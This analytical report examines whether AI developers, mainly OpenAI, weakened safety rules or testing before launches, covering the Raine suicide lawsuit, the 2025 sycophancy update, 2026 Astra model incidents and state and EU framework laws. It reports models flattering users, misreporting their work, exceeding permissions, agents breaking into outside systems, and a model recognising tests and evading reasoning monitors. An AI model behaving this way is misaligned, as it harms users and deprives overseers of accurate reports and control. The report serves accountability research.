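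But refusing to answer doesn't end a conversation, because the user can write again. To limit $n$, OpenAI would have needed a hard stop, such as closing the chat. The lawyers quote a passage from the 2022 guidelines that tells reviewers to refuse a request but doesn't mention ending the conversation. Repeated curt refusals might well have driven people away sooner, but whether that would have made them safer depends on where they went instead.

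Public advice for friends and relatives of suicidal people usually includes listening without judgement and staying with anyone in immediate danger. OpenAI's wording resembles that advice, but ChatGPT could offer only part of what the advice is meant to provide, because it couldn't call an ambulance or fetch a parent as a friend could. In August 2025 OpenAI said that, to protect users' privacy, it didn't refer self-harm cases to law enforcement.

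The only clinical advice the family cites is an open letter from a group of clinicians, dated 17 September 2025. The clinicians wanted ChatGPT to answer any mention of suicidal thoughts by immediately saying that it isn't human and can't give the support the user needs, and then directing the user to someone they trust or a crisis line. OpenAI marks a fairly similar answer as a violation in its February 2025 text. In that example, the model tells a suicidal user that it isn't a therapist, encourages them to find one and gives a crisis line number. OpenAI's preferred answer gives the same number but begins with sympathy.

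OpenAI and these clinicians disagreed, at least about how such a reply should begin. The letter doesn't show whether the 2024 wording was a weakening, since the family's lawyers chose it, it may not represent most clinicians, and OpenAI couldn't have considered it in 2024. OpenAI has written that domain experts contributed to the Model Spec, but not whether any of them worked in suicide prevention. If any did and recommended staying in the conversation, it would be hard to call that sentence a weakening made for commercial reasons.

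### The February 2025 revision

The family's second claim is that OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content on 12 February 2025. News outlets repeated it, including Bloomberg Law in *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025). But the Model Spec of May 2024 had no such list. OpenAI introduced one in February 2025 and left self-harm off it, as Ostrovsky correctly reports.

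OpenAI kept the ban itself word for word. The new version puts it under its own heading, "Do not encourage self-harm", and gives it the highest level of authority, so users and developers can't override it. In *News Alert* (2025), a summary for journalists, the family's side wrongly claimed that OpenAI had "downgraded" the ban to taking care in risky situations and trying to prevent imminent harm. The complaint is more accurate, since it acknowledges that the ban remained and argues that OpenAI knew it was ineffective.

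The move even made the ban stricter in one respect. In May 2024 OpenAI made an exception for requests to translate, summarise or otherwise rework text the user had supplied, and it covered the self-harm ban. In February 2025 OpenAI limited the exception to the types of content on the new list, which didn't include self-harm, so the ban now applied to these requests too.

Other edits were mixed. OpenAI added that the model should avoid "normalizing harmful behavior" and must always advise a user in imminent danger to seek immediate help. But in the passage on mental health, it changed "should not change or quit the conversation" to "should never". It also joined crisis resources to gentle encouragement with "and/or", which makes the resources sound more optional.

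The family could reply that emphasis matters when people use a document to train a model. A heading such as "Take extra care" sounds milder than one about disallowed content, and several paragraphs on how to sound supportive may influence trainers more than one sentence that prohibits something. That's plausible, but testing it would require comparing models trained on the two versions.

The lawyers also point out that Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 in April. They attribute the rise to the February text, which they call a "reprogramming". But publishing a document doesn't change a model that is already running, and OpenAI wrote in the same text that its production models did "not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A worsening crisis could also have led him to use ChatGPT more.

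In any case, OpenAI can't have made this revision to launch GPT-4o, because the model had already been public for nine months. OpenAI's next main model, GPT-4.5, came out 15 days later, but the family doesn't claim that OpenAI needed the new text to launch it.

### Did OpenAI have the launch in view, and did the launch need the change?

Edelson PC infers from the timing that OpenAI "strategically" removed the refusal rule just before releasing a model designed to hold people's attention. OpenAI says its goal is to be helpful, not to hold people's attention. The wording fits either account, since a company might tell its model never to quit a conversation because it wanted longer conversations or because it had seen its chatbot respond dismissively to people in distress. Comments on the drafts could help distinguish the two. A note about how long users stay would support the family's account,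 while a note about users in distress getting only a refusal would support OpenAI's.

The old-rule test has a clearer result. The 2022 guidelines were instructions to reviewers about how ChatGPT should respond, and they set no conditions for releasing a model. OpenAI could therefore have launched GPT-4o on 13 May with the 2022 text still in place. At worst, some of the model's answers would have departed from the guidelines.

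The conclusion would change if OpenAI had an internal release test, based on the older guidelines, that GPT-4o was going to fail. The family doesn't allege this, and the 100 per cent score on single questions is evidence against it, at least for requests for instructions. That score comes from a system card published in August 2025, so it may describe a later version of GPT-4o than the one OpenAI launched. It also doesn't show how the model would have scored under the old rule as the family reads it, which required refusing every conversation about suicide. Even with these limits, the evidence suggests that OpenAI probably didn't need to change the guidelines to launch GPT-4o.

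### The shortened testing

The testing allegation is separate and has better evidence. The main public source is a July 2024 Washington Post report based on interviews with OpenAI employees. One of them said the company "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". A member of the preparedness team, which tested for catastrophic risks, said the work had been "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it". That statement is important evidence because the speaker's team was responsible for the tests.

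According to the newspaper, the same person also said that a week had been enough to complete the tests. The family's lawyers omit this statement. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The week covered only the preparedness tests. OpenAI reported in its GPT-4o system card, published that August, that more than 100 outside testers had worked on versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. That gave them about two months before the public launch, and they continued for several weeks afterwards, while OpenAI was still holding back the new voice mode. Edelson's statement that OpenAI did "a week of testing instead of months" is therefore too broad. The reporting supports a narrower claim, that the company hurried one important set of tests to meet a deadline.

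Those tests covered persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. More time for them probably wouldn't have revealed how GPT-4o behaves with a distressed teenager after hundreds of messages. To learn that, OpenAI would have needed to test long conversations about self-harm. Edelson PC infers from the GPT-5 system card that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. If that's right, the choice of tests may have mattered more than the number of days spent on them.

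OpenAI doesn't appear to have changed a rule to shorten the tests. Its Preparedness Framework at the time set no minimum length for them. The lawyers write that the framework required extensive evaluation by highly qualified professionals and outside auditors for high-risk systems, but OpenAI had rated GPT-4o medium risk. That rating doesn't fully settle the question, because it depended on the hurried tests.

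The launch date almost certainly depended on the shorter testing if OpenAI had planned months of tests and a launch later in the year. So far, that plan is only the family's allegation, which the original test plan and launch schedule would confirm or refute.

Edelson PC connects the two complaints by arguing that the rushed launch also cut short the writing of the Model Spec and produced contradictory rules. But a rush in May 2024 can't explain some of the wording the firm cites, because OpenAI published it nine months later, in February 2025. For example, the firm says the model had to assume good intentions and couldn't ask users to clarify theirs. The first instruction is in the May 2024 text, but the ban on asking about intent is in the February 2025 text, in a passage on illegal behaviour. In May 2024, OpenAI told the model to ask clarifying questions when a request was markedly unclear.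 The milder heading "Take extra care", which the firm also cites, is from February 2025 too.

They make a similar mistake with OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". That admission was about an update released in late April 2025, after Adam Raine's death.

### OpenAI's defence and the state of the case

OpenAI answered the suit on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. In the filing, quoted in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI also said that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly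 reached out to people in his life.

This defence is about the cause of the death, so it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI loosened its rules. The company also didn't respond when Ostrovsky asked for comment on that claim. The two sides' accounts of the conversations are partly compatible, because ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and still given the harmful answers the family quotes.

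If the model did give those answers, it broke a ban that appears in both versions of OpenAI's Model Spec. The main failure would then be that the model didn't follow its rules, which is serious but different from OpenAI loosening them. The family replies that the instruction to keep talking made the ban harder to follow.

When OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025, no jury had heard the evidence. The family based its argument about the rules on documents OpenAI had published. It also claimed that internal data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises after May 2024, but it made this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things their client believes but can't yet prove.

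The amendment may produce better evidence because it makes the rule changes part of the suit, so the family can now demand the drafts and the reviewers' instructions. Other suits, such as the one in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), might bring out some of the same records. Anyone judging the accusation should check the San Francisco Superior Court docket for case CGC-25-628528 for later rulings and exhibits.

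### The propositions and the records that would decide them

| Proposition | Public evidence | Strongest rival explanation | Record that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety rule changed | The 2022 and 2024 texts differ, but the older one may not have covered distressed users | OpenAI first published in May 2024 what its trainers were already doing | Dated instructions to reviewers from 2022 to May 2024, with their sample answers |
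| The change weakened the rule | The model had to stay in the conversation, and OpenAI admits that safeguards can fail in long ones; the ban on enabling self-harm remained | Listening and giving crisis resources protects people better than a flat refusal | The expert advice OpenAI received, and tests of both approaches in long conversations |
| OpenAI made the change with the launch in view | OpenAI published the text five days before the launch | OpenAI was preparing a general document on behaviour and published it when the draft was ready | The editing history of the sentence about not quitting, and staff comments on it |
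| The launch, or its date, depended on the change | None; the 2022 guidelines set no conditions for a release | OpenAI could have launched GPT-4o under the old text | The release checklist for GPT-4o and its results on the self-harm tests |
| Separate accusation: OpenAI shortened its testing to keep the date | Employees told the Washington Post that preparedness tests were squeezed into a week | A week was enough for those tests, and outside testers had been working since March | The original test plan, the testers' logs and the launch calendar |

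## Whether the checks have held when a launch was at stake

A developer can launch a model that its own testers had doubts about without changing any of its rules, and it can hold back a model that no published rule stops it from releasing. These decisions show more about reviewers' influence than a written procedure does, because a company can ignore a good procedure. Most of the known cases come from OpenAI.

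### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and gave its fullest explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its users when it should be honest with them.

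OpenAI's automated tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. But some of the experts who talk to each model before launch said the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy.

The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a release. So its testers' doubts didn't trigger any rule. OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". It doesn't say who made the decision. Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was to overrule the testers on the basis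 of automated tests and user comparisons.

The user comparison was also a poor check for this fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes probably made the model more agreeable. It then judged the update partly by the same kind of ratings. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, even if it has other faults.

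OpenAI probably had little to lose by waiting. The older GPT-4o was already available, and OpenAI didn't announce the update because it expected the changes to be subtle. OpenAI mentions no rival or deadline in its account. It might have left those out because it was explaining its own mistake, but misplaced trust in the numbers is enough to explain why it didn't wait.

OpenAI then made its rules stricter. It promised to treat deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user comparisons were favorable. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI made these promises in a blog post, so a later weakening of them might not appear in any changelog.

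### The report on shortened testing

Two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from several months in the past. Some people testing o3 had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. It launched o3 five days after the report. METR, one of the outside groups, wrote at the time that it had done its evaluation over a relatively short period.

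As with GPT-4o, managers could shorten the tests without changing OpenAI's framework or asking for an exception. The report doesn't establish who decided to shorten them for o3, or what OpenAI would have lost by testing longer.

OpenAI's reply is reasonable in principle, but the automation would have to be very good. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities had come to light only two months into the work. Suppose such an ability takes 60 days to find on average, and testers are equally likely to find it on any day. The chance that they find it within $t$ days is

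$$1 - e^{-t/60},$$

which is 95 per cent for six months and 11 per cent for a week. To get back to 95 per cent in a week, OpenAI would have to search about 26 times faster. That's plausible for fixed questions that a computer can ask thousands of times. It's less plausible for experts who need time to think of new attacks. A list of the tests OpenAI ran on GPT-4 and on o3, with the hours people spent on each, would be much more informative than the number of days.

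### What a cancelled launch can prove

Suppose it would cost a company $C$ to hold a model back. Releasing it would cost $D$ in lost business, because the fault makes it a worse product, and $R$ in expected legal and political trouble. A company that cared only about money would hold the model back whenever $D + R$ was greater than $C$. A cancelled launch is therefore strong evidence of a working safety check only if

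$$C > D + R.$$

$C$ is small if the company already sells a nearly identical model. $D$ is large if customers would notice the fault themselves, and $R$ is large if prosecutors and legislators are watching. Outsiders can't measure these well, but they can often tell whether one was unusually large or small.

By the same reasoning, the GPT-4o update is quite informative. Delaying the update would have done OpenAI little harm, but it launched anyway, so its testers' impressions evidently had little influence at the time.

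The known cases are also a skewed sample, because a company has much more reason to announce a cancellation that makes it look careful than to announce that a manager overruled a tester and nothing went wrong.

### The pause and release of GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes what the company stopped.

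OpenAI wrote stricter security requirements for its research systems and let some Astra training and tests continue where they met those requirements. A "significant number" of other Astra workloads stayed paused, and safety research was to move to the more secure systems first. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and graders reward its results. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

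In August OpenAI had found only that Astra might be Critical, so the Preparedness Framework's ban on developing a Critical model before specifying its safeguards may not yet have applied. But OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began the launch two days later. To have complied, it must have specified the safeguards by then. The date it did so would show whether it continued any work the framework prohibited. OpenAI presents the pause as a company decision and doesn't name the people who ordered it.

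OpenAI said the new requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. These were real burdens, but they fell on research. Determining whether the pause also delayed Astra's launch would require the launch calendar from before July.

Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at launch. OpenAI could still sell the model for other work while holding back its most dangerous ability, so it gave up much less to meet the safety requirement than it would have by cancelling the launch.

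The pause shows that OpenAI will slow down after a serious public failure, but it's weaker evidence that the company's checks work beforehand. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

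A less famous case is somewhat better evidence. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused a limited group of employees' access to a model built for long tasks after noticing failures that its earlier tests had missed. It restored limited access after building new tests and adding monitoring. The post is dated 20 July, before the outcry over Hugging Face, so the outcry can't explain the decision. However, the model had only a few users and OpenAI wasn't about to launch it, so waiting was fairly easy.

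When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a large improvement on a new test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI built the test itself, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GPT-6 Astra as already very good at recognising when someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

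### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. According to Wall Street Journal excerpts quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had got worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

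The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI didn't say what score would have met it. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for honesty. But OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o update that deception could block a launch, and here it apparently did. Jain gave most of the public explanation, but it isn't clear whether she made the decision as the chief executive's designee, recommended it or only announced it.

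OpenAI probably lost less from the cancellation than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks, so customers still had a very similar model. OpenAI also hoped to reuse the underlying model for further training. And it seems to have sold GPT-6.1 Sol, the smaller model of the same generation, since ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that GPT-6.2 Sol kept GPT-6.1 Sol's price.

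Releasing the model could have hurt OpenAI badly. Businesses don't want an assistant that misreports its work, and Sam Altman said on CNBC that cancelling the model was part of the normal course of business, because it wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny that week. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from developing new models without further safeguards, and OpenAI was apologising to Australia for breaking into government websites. According to Mother Jones, it was reportedly investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

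But Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and thezvi thought the cancellation left Anthropic in a strong position. OpenAI had also just paused training of its most capable models because one in training had reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network controls. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since said that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic had separately delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. A pause puts a lab at less of a disadvantage if its main rival is pausing too, but OpenAI may not have known about Anthropic's delay in September.

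Overall, this is moderate evidence that a safety finding can stop a major OpenAI release. A company with purely commercial motives might well have made the same decision, but it would still have needed tests that could find the fault and managers willing to act on the results. OpenAI had lacked both for sycophancy in April 2025.

OpenAI soon used the decision in its defence. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Tom Duff Gordon, one of the company's policy executives, told British MPs it was evidence that "we are not racing to the bottom". He said the model "didn't refuse enough" and hadn't progressed enough in alignment. Refusing too little isn't quite the fault Jain described, though Duff Gordon may have been summarising loosely.

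### Did GPT-6.2 Astra meet the same bar?

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after cancelling its predecessor. The launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when it reported on its work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest about its work than GPT-6 Astra. Either GPT-6.2 Astra had a milder or narrower form of the same problem, or OpenAI had lowered its standard for release.

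OpenAI reported other setbacks. The new model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when someone was testing it. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its resistance to jailbreaks had fallen, and OpenAI adjusted which risky requests the model refused.

None of this proves that OpenAI relaxed its standard. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been far worse, and the card doesn't suggest that its successor also exceeded its permissions more often. OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring of misaligned behaviour by then, and a company can reasonably accept a slightly less reliable model if the company is more likely to catch the failures. OpenAI had also tightened access to the version with fewer cyber refusals.

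Comparing how GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 scored on "blocker deception" would settle the matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on this behavior, which presumably means concealing what stopped the model from finishing a task. If Astra scored much worse, OpenAI probably fixed enough of the fault. If the two scored about the same, someone should ask what changed between September and November. It could be a rule, a safeguard or the company's willingness to wait.

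Meta has also cited a delay as evidence of its caution. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, so he had an interest in showing that companies can restrain themselves. Judging the delay would require the same facts as for GPT-6.1 Astra, above all what the reviewers found and whether Meta fixed it before launch.

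### Would OpenAI's new practices have caught these failures?

News of the GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation broke on the day OpenAI published new guidelines for training its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still writing the framework that would codify these practices.

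Under this plan, a safety case would include written dissents, in which staff explain how the training run could go wrong. Senior leaders would have to approve the safety case and could veto some activities, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI scraps debut of AI model as it sets new guardrails*. Thezvi lists the approvers as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical measures, such as reviews of training data, attacks on the company's own sandboxes (the sealed environments in which models train), and records that nobody can alter.

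| Failure | Relevant practice | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's training rewarded agreeable answers | Reviewing training data and adjusting the graders | Possibly, if the reviewers had looked for flattery |
| Managers launched GPT-4o's update over testers' doubts | Written dissents and a leader's veto | Only if OpenAI also used them for releases, and the leader trusted testers over favourable data |
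| Testers had only days in 2025 | A written account of the remaining risks | It might have exposed missing tests, but it sets no minimum time |
| Agents reached Hugging Face and OpenAI didn't notice | Attacks on its own sandboxes, and live monitoring that can pause a run | Probably, at least by detecting the problem sooner |
| GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work and exceeded its permissions | Alignment tests throughout training | Existing tests caught it before release; these might have caught it earlier |

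The guidelines' main limitation is that they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. They would not have covered the decision to launch the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts. OpenAI partly addressed this in November by saying that a model needs a safety review before each new stage, but it didn't extend the three leaders' vetoes to launches.

Whether a veto works also depends on who holds it. All three approvers are managers at the company that wants to launch the model. Thezvi would add the board and some of the technical staff, so that the power isn't concentrated at one level of management. That would have helped the GPT-4o testers if at least one of them had been given a vote.

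Older industries have learned that a safety case can become a formality. After a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review found that its safety case was full of errors, largely because the people who wrote it already assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI developer with a launch date has a stronger reason to assume its model is safe. The dissents may therefore be the most valuable part of OpenAI's plan, because someone has to write down the case against going ahead while there is still time to act on it.

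The outside evaluators who began working inside OpenAI in November could check whether the safety cases are sound. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says their first assessments will complement the safety cases, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable.

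However, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher told Apollo that a manager had ignored a written dissent to keep a launch date, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

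## What the law requires when a safety rule changes

OpenAI agreed to its embedded assessments voluntarily and could end them more easily than it could drop a legal duty. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted rules on safety frameworks, but none clearly stops a developer from loosening its framework the day before a launch. The rules mostly govern whom the developer has to tell about the change, how soon, and in how much detail.

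### California's SB 53

The main American law is SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its strictest duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk. The framework must cover their thresholds and safeguards, and how they review them when deciding to release a model or use it extensively internally.

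The law requires a company to keep the promises in its framework, though the company still chooses what to promise. If it breaks them, the state attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 26 minutes, so the fine alone would rarely be reason enough to delay a launch. A public finding that the company broke the law could cost it much more.

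A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need approval, and it doesn't have to give notice or wait before using the new rule. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "material modification", so the company initially decides whether it has to publish anything. California's Department of Technology must review some of the law's definitions every year, such as "frontier model", but "material modification" isn't among the terms it must review.

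SB 53 is also unclear about which version of the framework binds the company during the 30 days, and two readings are plausible. One is that the company must follow the framework on its website until it posts a new one, because the same sentence requires it to publish and comply with a framework. The company could then still change a rule the day before a launch, but it would have to publish the change first. The other reading is that a new rule can take effect before it is published, because otherwise the 30 days would make little sense.

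The company must report on the model itself sooner, by launch day. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as this report. Meta's full report on Muse Spark is dated almost three weeks after the launch, so anyone checking Meta's compliance would need to find out what it had published by launch day.

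SB 53 also bars a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The company may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must say what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

Under California's SB 53, giving a model to employees doesn't count as deploying it, so the company doesn't have to publish a report. The company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. When Anthropic's employees got Claude Mythos Preview on the day the company's new policy took effect, SB 53 didn't require Anthropic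 to tell the public.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof. Each time a signatory updates its framework, it must include a version number, a date and a changelog "describing how and why" the framework has changed. It must also give the unredacted text to the regulator, the European AI Office, within five business days of the update being "confirmed". An update is confirmed when it has received the approvals required by the company's own procedures, which can come weeks before publication.

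The company also sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must give detailed reasons why the risks are acceptable and describe how the company decided to proceed. The company can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith, but it must still send an interim report with those reasons without delay.

The Code could prevent last-minute changes by requiring signatories to have confirmed their framework at least two weeks before placing "the model" on the market. If this requirement covers updates, a company can't loosen a threshold less than two weeks before a launch that relies on the change. But the requirement is in the part on creating a framework, and the part on updating one has no such waiting period. Elsewhere the Code mentions frameworks and their updates separately. It therefore seems more likely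 that the two weeks apply only to the original framework. The AI Office could still argue that they also apply to updates, since signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

The public is entitled to much less. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive information. The Code sets no deadline for publishing the summaries.

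### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), sets the same duty to comply as California's law and the same 30-day deadline for publishing a modified framework with a justification. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the earlier version.

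New York also has an office that can make rules. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services. If its powers allow it, the office could define a material modification or say what a justification must contain, without a new law.

Illinois requires outside audits under SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance. The audits are annual and start in 2028. The duty to have a framework also starts only that year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the law also sets requirements for what auditors can see and for reporting and publishing their results. In California,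 an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law does not require them.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also provides for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). President Trump signed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court. A signatory that hid a change from its auditor would break its commitment, but that alone wouldn't break the law.

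### A threshold loosened on Monday and a launch on Tuesday

Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more on a test of cyberattack skill. On Monday 6 March 2028, the chief executive approves a new threshold of 70. On Tuesday, the company launches a model that scored 60, without the extra safeguards that the old threshold would have required. The table shows the latest dates by which people would be able to find out about the change under each set of rules, assuming that the laws haven't changed by then and that the Code's two-week rule doesn't apply to updates.

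| Rules | The public | The regulator | An auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Summary of the model's assessment by 7 March; new framework and justification by 5 April | The same documents on the same dates | No audit required |
| EU Code | A summary if necessary, with no deadline | Reasons for launching by about 7 March; new framework and changelog by 13 March | No audit of the change required |
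| Illinois | A report on the model by 7 March | The same report | At the next annual audit, which may be in 2029 |
| White House accord | Nothing guaranteed by law | Nothing guaranteed by law | Depends on the auditor's agreement with the company |

On launch day, the company's website could still show the old threshold. If the company publishes the score of 60, a careful reader will notice the conflict and may wrongly conclude that the company ignored its rule. If the company says only that the model "did not reach our threshold", most readers will assume that it scored below 50. California's attorney general might call that misleading, and the company could reply that the statement was true under the rule it was using.

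The company has to justify the change by 5 April, but it could do so by writing that it had "updated the cyber threshold to reflect better testing", without giving the old or new number. A reader who had saved the old framework could find the change, but SB 53 doesn't require the company to keep the old text online.

The AI Office would be better informed. Around the time of the launch, it would have the company's reasons for launching. It would also have the new framework within a week, and should already have the old one to compare it with. But it must keep what signatories send it confidential where EU law requires this, so the public might not benefit.

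The auditor would know most about the company but could still miss the change. *Silent Revision* notes that an auditor who works only from the current text treats every earlier change as the new baseline. In 2029 the auditor could correctly find that the company had complied, because a score of 60 was below the threshold of 70. To catch the change, the auditor would have to ask for every version in force during the year and check each launch against the version before it.

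Developers can disclose a rule change sooner than the law requires. OpenAI published its 2025 revision the day before it launched o3, and Meta announced its 2026 revision on the day it launched Muse Spark. A company that waited the full 30 days to disclose a change would be less open than either, but it would still comply with the law.

### Should developers have to list every change?

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. In the example, the company would have to write that it had raised the threshold from 50 to 70 and that this weakened the commitment. A company can satisfy California and the EU without that sentence, because a justification explains why a framework changed, and a changelog that says "how" it changed can stop at a general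 description. There is no sign yet that the duty to justify changes has made developers more precise. They did not fully announce 60 per cent of material changes in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent in those since, though with only eight revisions the difference means little.

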